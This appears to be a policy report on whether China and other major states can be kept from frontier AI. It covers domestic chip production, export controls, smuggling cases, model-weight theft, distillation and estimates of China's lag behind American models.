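# Can major states be kept from frontier AI? Building, theft, copying and what follows for governance

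## What does it mean to say that major states cannot be kept from frontier AI?

Frontier AI means general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. A few American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the strongest models, and several Chinese companies are some months behind. These models write software, do research and find security holes in computer systems, so governments now see them as a source of national power. Much of AI policy therefore depends on whether one country can stop another from having them.

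A common view is that nobody can keep major states that are determined to get frontier AI, above all China, from getting it, whether by denying them inputs, guarding secrets, striking agreements or using force. This report calls that view "the assumption". People mostly use it as a premise for some other conclusion. In September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies had called for slower development, House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected a moratorium because "China will overlap us", according to NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). President Trump said the same day that "whoever wins AI, wins." Neither man explained in these remarks how China would get frontier AI, which matters because a policy that stops smuggling does nothing to stop espionage.

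### What goes into a frontier model, and what comes out

A developer needs compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. It also needs data, skilled people, a lot of money and algorithmic insights. These insights are the methods and know-how that make training cheaper or models better, and they are held in code, documents and people's heads.

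Training starts with a network of numbers set more or less at random. Chips run text through the network, compare its prediction of the next word with the word that followed, and shift the numbers slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. This repeats over trillions of words. In a later stage, the model attempts tasks such as programming, and training reinforces whatever worked. The developers then save the numbers, which are called the model weights. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model.

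Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Lock down the labs*, part of his *Situational Awareness* (2024), that a model is "just a large file of numbers on a server". A thief could therefore copy the result of thousands of people's work in a single intrusion. But the thief couldn't learn from the file how to build the next model, which is why Aschenbrenner worried at least as much about the theft of methods.

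People disagree about which input matters most, and the disagreement runs through the whole subject. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, puts compute first and calls the other inputs "irrelevant if the compute is insufficient". Aschenbrenner rated algorithmic progress as probably about equal to added compute. He took the trend in efficiency to be half an order of magnitude a year, so that the compute needed for a given result falls by a factor of 10^0.5, or roughly 3.2, each year and tenfold in two. On that figure, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 10,000 in two years' time, for anyone who knew the newer methods. If he is right, a rival with good spies can make up for a lot of missing hardware. Anthropic's reply is that labs find better methods by running experiments, which themselves take compute, so the country with more chips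 should also pull ahead on methods. (Anthropic sells models that compete with Chinese ones, and it has campaigned for chip controls, so it isn't a neutral judge here.)

### Five routes to a model

A state's most direct route to frontier AI is to build it at home, with domestic chips, data centres and researchers. Anthropic says China has world-class talent, cheap and abundant energy and plenty of data, but lacks enough home-made chips and the capital to pay for them.

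A state that can't make the chips can try to buy them where the seller's government allows it, smuggle them where it doesn't, or rent time on chips abroad over the internet. Renting may be the largest gap in export controls. In the Council on Foreign Relations' 2026 podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*, Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, said that the Chinese company DeepSeek could legally train its next model entirely on American cloud services.

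Spies can steal a model's weights or the algorithmic insights used to build it. Stealing the weights gives them a working model at once. If they steal the insights, they still have to do the training, but they can then go on to build successors. The defences also differ, because a laboratory can restrict access to a file, but employees can share know-how in a conversation at a party or take it with them to a new job. For weights, the think tank RAND has a scale of security levels from SL1, which is enough against amateurs, to SL5, which is meant to withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

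Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. It does not require breaking into the developer's systems. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect such outputs on a large scale.

Finally, a state can download an open-weight model, one whose weights its developer has published for anyone to run. Chinese laboratories often release their models this way, so this route helps China less than it helps countries that have no such laboratories.

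All of this is proliferation, the spread of a capability to more states or groups by any route. The routes also reinforce each other. According to Anthropic, Chinese laboratories have stayed close to the frontier by combining their own talent, chips obtained despite export controls, and distillation. Evidence that one route is narrow therefore does little to test the assumption that major states cannot be kept from frontier AI until someone has checked the others. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Avi Parrack says he thinks the United States has a solid lead, but calls it "functionally illusory" if China can close most of the gap overnight through distillation or theft.

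The copying routes have two limits, though. They all require chips, whether to run a stolen or downloaded model or to train a new one by distillation. Copying alone also gets a state no further than the model it copied. Aschenbrenner argues that a country far behind could overcome this second limit if the stolen model could do AI research on its own. The country could use it to develop a successor, and might close the gap or even pull ahead. How plausible this is depends on how far AI can automate its own development.

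### The claims inside the assumption

Someone who says that China will get frontier AI regardless is making several claims at once:

- Rivals can build it, with chips they make, buy, smuggle or rent.
- Rivals can steal it, or copy it by distillation and download.
- No agreement to hold back would last.
- No force, from sabotage to military attack, would work at a price anyone would pay.
- Rivals want it enough to bear the cost.

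Building and stealing are alternatives, so the argument needs only one of them to work, but it needs all three of the other claims. If China doesn't much want the frontier, or would keep to a deal, the argument fails even if China can build or steal frontier AI. Suppose someone gives each of the five claims an 80% chance and treats them as independent. The chance that at least one of building and stealing works is then 96%, and the chance that the whole argument holds is about 49% (0.96 × 0.8³). The claims surely aren't independent, since a government that badly wants the technology is also less likely to sign it away. The true figure should therefore be higher, but it is still well short of the confidence with which politicians usually state the conclusion.

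People who rely on the assumption emphasize different parts of it. Aschenbrenner emphasized theft. "At this rate, we're basically just handing superintelligence to the CCP," he wrote in 2024, referring to the Chinese Communist Party. His warning was about what would happen if security did not improve. He thought laboratories could defend their secrets if they took drastic measures, and he explicitly warned against fatalism, so his argument does not support the claim that theft is unstoppable.

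Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts more weight on rivals' ability to build frontier AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first. In January 2026 he had called even a substantial slowdown "fundamentally untenable", in a passage quoted by the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz in *On The Adolescence of Technology*. Mowshowitz complained that Amodei didn't even discuss building the capacity to slow down later if that proved necessary. By September Amodei had changed his mind about slowing, though not about stopping. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he argues for pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance without stopping development. He also urges democracies to seek coordination with authoritarian governments,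 but warns that verification, or checking that the other parties are keeping an agreement, is difficult.

Amodei holds that the United States can't stop developing frontier AI because China would carry on, and also that it should refuse to sell China chips because this will hold China back. The two claims are compatible, but only if the first means that China would eventually build frontier AI and the second means that it would do so later without the chips.

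Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disputes the conclusion. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he argues that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If that fails and China seems determined to race regardless, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing and look for ways to slow China down. He thinks making the technology safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead, and concludes that a deal is probably necessary. Lifland doesn't claim that China is incapable of building the technology. Johnson rejects a moratorium because China might overtake the United States, but Lifland treats that prospect as a reason to negotiate. His plan depends on whether an agreement could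 hold, which can't be determined from chip counts.

Others accept much of the assumption and draw a third conclusion, that societies should prepare for the technology to spread. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, argue that controlling which systems exist and where they go becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and they urge work on reducing the harm from a given level of spread. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* calls nonproliferation "brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint". That is a fair warning about a policy that relies on chips alone, but it seems to oversimplify the problem for states, which face separate obstacles to building, stealing and copying frontier AI.

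### Prevention, delay, lag and scale

"Kept from" can mean at least four things. Permanent prevention means a state never acquires a capability. Delay means it acquires the capability later than it otherwise would have, perhaps by years. Lag is how far a country's best models trail the best in the world, usually measured in months. A limit on scale means a state has the model but too few chips to run it widely.

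Most of the confusion comes from switching between the first two meanings. Anthropic's paper describes a scenario for 2028 in which the United States has tightened its chip controls and curbed distillation, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. When American laboratories release a new model that year, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. Even in this scenario, which is the outcome Anthropic hopes for, China is delayed but still gets the capability. Anthropic is advocating a policy, and its dates may well be wrong, but the logic doesn't depend on them. The fact that a state will eventually get a capability is not evidence that others can't delay it.

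Delay also differs from lag. A country's lag is how far it is behind the leader, while its delay is how far it is behind where it would have been if left alone. In June 2026, David Sacks, formerly the White House's "AI czar", put the American lead at six to nine months (Moriarty, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*, 2026). That lead equals the delay caused by American controls only if China would have been level without them. If China would have been ahead, the controls have delayed it by more than the lag, and if it would have trailed anyway, by less.

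A single figure for lag also leaves out differences between capabilities. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks which capabilities a country leads on, by how much and for how long, and points out that one country could have a model that is better at mathematics while another uses AI in more of its factories. Because the frontier moves, a country that stays exactly 18 months behind never has frontier AI in the strict sense, but it acquires every capability in turn. Keeping a country that far behind might count as success for someone worried about relative military power, but it would delay any particular capability, such as a model that can break into power grids unaided, by only 18 months.

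The value of a delay depends on how people use it. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that it is better to make the most of what she calls adaptation buffers. The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *Helen Toner* describes these as the time between the first demonstration of a capability and wide access to it. She is mainly concerned with terrorists and criminals, but the idea also applies to states. A few months may be enough to patch software against a new kind of attack, but Lifland's safety research would need years.

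People most often leave out scale. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much compute as China but leads by only a few months in research. Even if Chinese models caught up, he argues, the United States could run about nine times as many copies of its own in its economy and armed forces. The distinction between lag and scale also explains a dispute between McGuire and his colleague Sebastian Mallaby on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast. Mallaby supported the chip controls in 2022 but now doubts them. He says a gap of three to six months hardly matters if what counts is how quickly a country puts AI to use. McGuire answers that the controls have more effect as frontier models need more chips, and that without them China would be building some of the largest data centres in the world. Both could be right about the facts, because Mallaby is judging the controls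 by the lag and McGuire largely by scale.

### Which states count as major

A major state here means one with the money, engineers, industry and intelligence services to pursue several of the five routes at once as a national project. Few states qualify, and nearly all the evidence concerns China. Anthropic describes China as the only country besides the United States with well-resourced, highly talented laboratories pursuing the frontier. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Amodei has called it "second only to the United States in AI capabilities" and the country most likely to overtake the United States. China is also the main target of American chip controls.

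Aschenbrenner also names Russia, Iran and North Korea, but as states that might steal frontier AI. He rates their hackers highly and doesn't discuss their laboratories. They could use a stolen model only to the extent that they had the chips to run it. Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands matter because their companies make chips, memory or the machines that produce them, and efforts to deny other states frontier AI work poorly without their help.

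Relying on the single case of China limits what anyone can infer about other states. China has more of the ingredients for frontier AI than any other state the United States might want to hold back, so it is probably the hardest to keep from frontier AI. If chip controls fail against China, they might still work against Russia. But a laboratory that can't prevent theft by Chinese intelligence may not be able to prevent theft by the Russian or North Korean services either.

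## Which states could build frontier AI themselves, and how far behind are they?

China is probably the only country besides the United States that could build frontier AI on its own in the next several years. The main obstacle is that its factories make far too few good AI chips, though Chinese laboratories don't depend on those chips alone.

### Chips made in China

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, the Ascend series. SMIC, the country's most advanced chip manufacturer, now makes most of the processors for them. Analysts usually compare Huawei with Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market. TSMC manufactures Nvidia's designs in Taiwan.

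Anthropic's May 2026 paper cites an estimate that Huawei would produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* gives the same percentages as its high case, but Anthropic doesn't mention that they are high estimates. That case assumes Huawei makes two million AI chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. In McGuire's middle case, with half as many chips, the share is under 3% in 2026 and 1% in 2027.

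*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) gives a newer estimate that is almost the same, putting Nvidia's output for 2026 at roughly 25 times Huawei's. It was published by the research group Epoch AI, which measures output in "H100-equivalents", named after an Nvidia chip that went on sale in 2022. Huawei's 1.5 million chips equal 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's 5.9 million chips equal 23 million, so Huawei's share is just under 4%. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty range, that share reaches only 6%. The estimate only approximates a comparison of China and the United States, because it omits smaller Chinese chipmakers such as Cambricon and the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves.

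People have underestimated Huawei before, though. In June 2025 the US Department of Commerce said China would make 200,000 AI chips that year. McGuire's high case for 2025 was 800,000, deliberately set at four times the department's figure, and Epoch AI now thinks Huawei produced that many. Much of that output contained foreign parts. According to McGuire, TSMC had illicitly made nearly three million Ascend dies (the silicon that does the computing) for Huawei in 2023 and 2024. Chinese firms had also stockpiled more than ten million stacks of foreign memory before American controls on it took effect.

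Memory is now the main bottleneck. An AI chip spends much of its time waiting for data, so the best ones sit next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which China has only begun to make in quantity. By Epoch AI's breakdown, about 750,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips for 2026 use a slower kind of memory that Chinese factories can supply. Another 430,000 use foreign HBM that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled in by 2025, 80,000 use newly smuggled HBM, and only 240,000 use Chinese HBM. The stockpile should run out this year, and with Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

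The processors themselves are less of a constraint on how many AI chips China can make, but their quality is a problem. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, expected SMIC's capacity for advanced chips to grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027, and thought Ascend production needed 20,000 at most. Manufacturers print circuits onto silicon with light, a step called lithography. The finest circuits need extreme-ultraviolet machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes and which it is barred from selling to China. SMIC has to print the same layer several times with older machines, which is slower and wastes more chips. Epoch AI puts SMIC's best process in mass production at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. It doesn't expect China to have its own advanced lithography machines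 until after 2030.

Huawei hopes to get around this by stacking one layer of circuits on another. Most of the equipment for bonding two layers is outside the export controls, and Huawei is already trying the method on phone chips. Stacking large AI chips is much harder. If 70% of phone-sized dies have no defects, the same defect rate would leave only about 12% of large AI dies usable. A stack needs two good dies, so about half of the phone stacks would work, but only about 1% of the AI stacks would. Huawei plans its first stacked AI chip for 2030.

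In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, China's memory expansion goes very well and Huawei makes the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030. That would still be a small share of American production by then, but it's between half and three quarters of what Nvidia will ship in 2026. So China could fall further behind in relative terms and still have enough compute to train models far beyond today's. The absolute amount of compute matters when the concern is whether China could reach a particular dangerous capability.

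### Imported chips, electricity, people and money

China has more compute than Huawei's output would suggest. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Huawei's output is too small to account for that 10%, and most of the rest is presumably foreign chips, which China bought legally at first and later also smuggled.

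The 10% also leaves out computers that Chinese companies rent abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts the foreign cloud computing available to China in 2026 at the equivalent of one million H100s, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. If that's right, rented chips give China more compute this year than Huawei's production does. They are also easier to cut off. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes American moves in November against smuggled chips, chips rented abroad and distillation.

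China's greatest strength is electricity. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, argue that its huge expansion of power generation could help narrow the gap in AI. Cheap power partly makes up for worse chips, since an operator can run more of them. But China still has far to go. Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China, has about 7% of the compute of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite pictures to identify the cooling units on the campus roofs and worked out how much computing equipment they could keep cool. They estimate that about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips, Huawei's best of 2025, and 8,000 older ones are running there, which together equal about 81,000 H100s (range 36,000 to 141,000).

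McGuire, who supports strict chip controls, thinks China equals or surpasses the United States in research talent. But Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, says many Chinese researchers go to American laboratories for the higher pay, the colleagues and the much larger supply of compute. China's shortage of chips therefore also drives away some of its researchers.

The same may be true of capital. American cloud companies invest about seven times as much in AI data centres as Chinese ones, and McGuire cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the ratio will reach nine by 2027. McGuire says the gap exists because Chinese companies can't get enough chips to fill more buildings. If money were the only obstacle, Beijing could probably provide it, since a state can fund projects that no company could justify. Chinese companies certainly want the chips. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces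 for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports that Huawei based its revenue forecast on orders it already had from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, and that Chinese factories can barely keep up.

### How many chips does a frontier model take?

Percentages of Nvidia's output don't say whether China has enough chips to train a frontier model. A simple formula gives a rough answer:

chips needed = training operations / (operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds)

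A training run of 5×10^26 operations, roughly the size of the largest runs in 2025, would take about 207,000 chips running for 100 days (8.64 million seconds). This assumes that each chip can theoretically do 8×10^14 operations per second, which is close to an Ascend 910C, and reaches 35% of that speed in practice (its utilisation). Each chip would then complete about 2.4×10^21 operations during the run.

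That is slightly more than the 200,000 chips that the Department of Commerce expected China to make in all of 2025. By that estimate, China could just about have trained one such model if every new chip had gone to a single project. By Epoch AI's estimate of 800,000, it could have trained nearly four at once. A policymaker could reach opposite conclusions about China's ability to build frontier AI depending on which estimate they used.

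The answer also moves a lot with the other inputs:

| Change to the example | Chips needed |
|---|---|
| None | 207,000 |
| The run lasts 200 days | 103,000 |
| Utilisation falls to 20% | 362,000 |
| The chips are Ascend 950s (about 5×10^14 operations per second) | 331,000 |
| The run is 4.2 times larger | 868,000 |
| Better methods cut the operations needed by a factor of 3.2 | 65,000 |

Huawei's chips risk low utilisation because the company's software is years less mature than Nvidia's. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers. DeepSeek then went back to Nvidia. Chinese laboratories have a strong incentive to improve Huawei's software because they may soon have no alternative, and progress could be quick once they work on it full time.

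The compute used in frontier training runs has grown by an average factor of 4.2 a year since 2018, according to McGuire. If that trend held from 2025, a frontier run in 2026 would take about 2.1×10^27 operations. Finishing it in 100 days would require about 700,000 H100-equivalents, or 80% of Huawei's output for 2026 and 3% of Nvidia's. If growth continued at the same pace, a 100-day run in 2027 would require about 2.9 million, more than three times Huawei's 2026 output. China can supplement Huawei's output with older, imported and rented chips, so a national project could still attempt a run of that size, but it would leave little compute for experiments or for running the finished model.

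The last row of the table is more favorable to China. On Aschenbrenner's figure for yearly progress in methods, a model as good as the best of 2025 would take 65,000 such chips in 2026. The Horinger site alone has more than that. Chinese chip production looks adequate for following the frontier, which takes fewer chips every year, but badly inadequate for leading, which takes more.

China and quite a few other countries can afford a single training run. Epoch AI assumes a price of around $20,000 for the better version of the Ascend 950, so 331,000 of them would cost $6.6 billion, not counting buildings and power.

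### How far behind are Chinese models?

Estimates of how far Chinese models lag behind American ones range from two to ten months. The usual method is to find how much earlier an American model first matched a Chinese model's score on a set of tests.

Epoch AI measures the gap with its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. From 2023 to January 2026, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Every model at the frontier over that period was American.

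Other measures compare open-weight models with closed ones. Because the best open-weight models are Chinese, people often treat this gap as China's lag. Epoch AI finds that the gap on the same index has averaged four months since January 2026. The gap is larger in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found in October that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. A general score can therefore understate the lag in one of the skills that governments care about most.

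The smallest recent estimate of the lag comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored the same on a general index as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which came out 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. Kimi was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, 29 days later, so Raschka put the lag at 93 days. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) notes that customers could already use Kimi over the internet on 23 October, which would make the lag 52 days. All three figures are valid, but the lag on launch day measures how fast a laboratory can catch up with a particular model, while the lag on an ordinary day shows what a country has to work with.

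A country can be "four months behind" and have more than four months of normal progress to make up. Epoch AI estimates that open models trail closed ones by four months, or 8 points on its index. It also reports that the frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, and at that rate 8 points would take about seven months. Both can be true if the frontier rose faster than usual in 2026, or if it rose in jumps.

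Tests that developers can't see in advance deserve more weight. *How far behind are open models?* compares open and closed models on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on the public ones but eight to ten on the private ones. A laboratory can tune a model for public tests, or the questions can leak into its training data, so public scores probably understate the gap. Developers also choose which results to publish. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counts 35 tests in Moonshot's July announcement of an earlier model, Kimi K3, which beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them. An independent index, however, ranked K3 below Sol.

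Unreleased models are harder to account for. Raschka points out that American laboratories may have reached a given score privately well before releasing a model that shows it, in which case release dates understate their lead. But Anthropic says Chinese laboratories now seem to be keeping their best models proprietary too, so measures that use only open-weight models may overstate China's lag. The gap could also soon grow to as much as nine months as export controls and a crackdown on distillation take effect, according to Ahmed (2026) in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

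### Other states

The United States and China have received about 82% of the AI compute that Bogaart and colleagues report. Probably no other country could equip a frontier project today without American or Chinese suppliers.

The Gulf states have money and energy, and they buy chips in large numbers. In 2025, the United States planned to sell 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips to the United Arab Emirates. McGuire calculates that these chips had about half the processing power of all the AI chips Huawei made in China that year. But Washington decides whether such sales go ahead, so the Emirates could hardly use the chips to build something that Washington wanted to stop.

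South Korea and Japan are in nearly the opposite position. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung supply Nvidia with high-bandwidth memory, and Japan's Tokyo Electron and Disco make equipment for chip factories. Neither country has a frontier AI laboratory or a chip designer that rivals Nvidia. They could try to build a supply chain with Taiwan and the Netherlands, but replacing the tools from American companies such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA would surely take years.

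France has Mistral, Europe's best-known developer of language models, but Mistral relies on Nvidia chips. Britain has a lot of research talent, much of it at Google DeepMind, which belongs to an American company. India has plenty of engineers and a huge market, but it has no frontier laboratory and buys its AI chips abroad. Russia looks worst placed, because Western sanctions stop it from buying advanced chips openly, and China, its most likely supplier, doesn't have enough for itself.

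## Do chip export controls stop a rival state, or only slow it?

China is short of AI chips partly because its factories can't make enough good ones and partly because the United States restricts what it can buy. The controls have left China with much less compute than it would otherwise have, yet its laboratories are still only months behind the frontier. People disagree about whether tighter controls would widen that gap or just lead China to stop needing American chips sooner.

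### How the controls work

An American export control is usually a licence requirement. To ship a controlled item to China, a company must apply to the Department of Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which can approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions.

BIS decides which finished chips count as advanced mainly by their total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 manages about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. BIS set its main threshold at 4,800 in 2023. Chipmakers can respond to a TPP limit by improving features it doesn't cover, such as memory speed. Nvidia did this with the H20, a chip for the Chinese market with a TPP of about 2,400 and very fast memory, which was slow at training but good at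 running trained models.

The rules also cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology, which is why TSMC may not manufacture Huawei's AI chips in Taiwan. TSMC made them anyway in 2023 and 2024. Chip factories must now presume that an advanced chip is a restricted AI chip unless they can show otherwise, and a November 2026 rule gives them fewer ways to show it, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

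The United States has had separate export controls on high-bandwidth memory since December 2024, though Chinese stockpiles delayed their effect. Controls on chipmaking machines take even longer to have an effect, but each machine that China doesn't get would have produced chips for years. The United States can't restrict these machines alone, because the most important ones come from the Netherlands and Japan. Both countries still let Chinese factories buy many older models.

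In November 2026 BIS issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) to try to close the gap that let Chinese companies rent chips abroad. Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centres already supplying these companies with that much computing power have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

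"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. A training run the size of the largest in 2025 would take about 60 years on that many chips (at 35% utilisation), so the threshold is low enough to stop frontier training at any one site. BIS counts data centres together if they share workloads over a network, which should stop a company from splitting a large run between them. But copies of a finished model don't need to communicate with each other, so it seems a Chinese company could rent 700 chips at each of a hundred unconnected sites and serve many customers.

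The rule has other gaps. It exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that picks videos or products for users, although the same chips can train language models and an outsider would struggle to tell what they were being used for. It also covers only chips that cross a border or change hands abroad, so renting chips in a data centre in the United States appears to remain legal.

### Four years of tightening and loosening

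Morrison Foerster describe the controls as having expanded since 2022 "in fits and starts".

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS restricts sales to China of the best AI chips and of the machines for making them |
| October 2023 | BIS tightens the limits to catch weakened chips that Nvidia had designed for China |
| December 2024 | BIS adds high-bandwidth memory |
| January 2025 | The outgoing Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system |
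| April–May 2025 | The Trump administration blocks the H20, then announces that it won't enforce the Diffusion Rule |
| July 2025 | The administration lets H20 sales resume |
| December 2025 | Trump agrees to sales of the H200, a much stronger chip |
| January 2026 | BIS starts to review H200-class sales case by case, where it had nearly always refused them |
| April 2026 | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick says that China has bought none of the newly allowed chips |
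| June 2026 | Commerce cuts off foreigners' access to two Anthropic models for 18 days |
| November 2026 | BIS restricts remote access and requires licences for five more countries |
| December 2026 | House Republicans release a defence bill with further chip controls |

The loosening of export controls in late 2025 could have been very large. BIS approved sales of more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, out of 3.4 million that companies had asked to sell, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). An H200 computes about as fast as an H100 and has more memory, so the approved chips would have at least matched Huawei's entire 2026 output, as estimated by Epoch AI. Some of the buyers were on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged links to the Chinese military, according to CNA's *US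 signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026).

But the records, dated 11 May, list the chips as "Approved, not shipped". That fits Lutnick's statement in April. Beijing had been pressing Chinese companies to buy domestic chips, and Nvidia has since said that it stopped shipping H200s to China. Some of the approved chips may have shipped later under amended licences. As far as anyone has shown, though, the loosening added little to China's compute, so it can't explain why Chinese models stayed so close to the frontier this year.

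Much depends on the people who grant the licences. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, reports that the head of BIS pressed staff to speed up the approvals. The November rule also came about oddly, since BIS's own press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it.

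Congress is now trying to take some of these decisions away from the administration. The annual defence bill, whose text came out on 8 December, would give Congress power over exports of advanced chips, make businesses track their chips, and push allies to restrict more chipmaking equipment through the MATCH Act. McGuire says the bill would ban sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, for 18 months (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). It would also make Commerce require licences for remote access. He says negotiators softened the MATCH Act, though it would still stop sales of several important machines that China can buy today. The House could vote within days. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip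 Sales to China*), so the measures have a good chance of becoming law if they stay in the text.

### Smuggling and what enforcement can do about it

Smugglers usually buy chips through a company in a country that can import them, then send them on to China under false papers. In November 2025 the US Justice Department charged four people in Florida over the export of 400 older Nvidia A100s through Malaysia and Thailand. In December it announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. Others in the network allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up brand.

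The largest case so far came in March 2026, when prosecutors in New York charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder. They allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers as a front for Chinese customers, and that at least $510 million of them went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025. The defendants allegedly showed inspectors dummy servers.

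Assuming $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, the Texas case involved about 4,000 chips and the New York case, with $510 million of servers, about 13,000. Both numbers are small compared with Huawei's output, but they exclude smuggling that went undetected. The total is very uncertain. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

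The unresolved case of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, could change this assessment. *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026) reports that the Commerce and Justice departments have been investigating the company since 2024 on suspicion of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports that put its deals with Nvidia at $12 billion, which would buy about 300,000 chips at the same price. Only some of them may have gone to China, but Chinese customers could also have used the chips remotely.

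BIS now requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because it considers the risk of diversion there too high. Subsidiaries of American companies are exempt if they report their shipments. BIS also threatens import restrictions and tighter licensing against countries that tolerate evasion. These measures should make the usual smuggling routes slower and more expensive, but smugglers can set up front companies in another country faster than BIS can write a rule to cover it.

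Location checks would make it harder to hide a chip after the sale. A trusted server sends the chip a random message, the chip signs it with a secret key built into its hardware, and the server times the reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond:

maximum distance in kilometres = 300 × round-trip time in milliseconds / 2

If a server in Singapore gets a reply in 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would take at least 17 milliseconds to reply. Someone cheating could delay the reply but couldn't make it arrive any sooner than that, so the chip couldn't pass for one nearby unless someone extracted its key and put a copy in Singapore. The check would catch dummy servers immediately, without anyone having to count boxes in a warehouse.

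Location checks don't reveal who is using a chip, however, so they do nothing about Chinese companies that rent chips in Malaysia. They also can't recover a smuggled chip. If smugglers kept their chips offline, the seller would notice the missing responses and could refuse the customer further orders, but the chips would go on working. The checks can't cover older chips that lack the necessary keys or software. They are therefore most useful against a smuggler who wants to keep buying for years.

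### How much delay do the controls buy?

In the 2028 scenario that Anthropic hopes for, tighter chip controls and a curb on distillation put American models 12 to 24 months ahead. A rough calculation helps to judge that figure. Suppose two countries know the same methods and devote the same share of their compute to their largest training run. Then:

lag in months = 12 × ln(compute ratio) / ln(yearly growth at the frontier)

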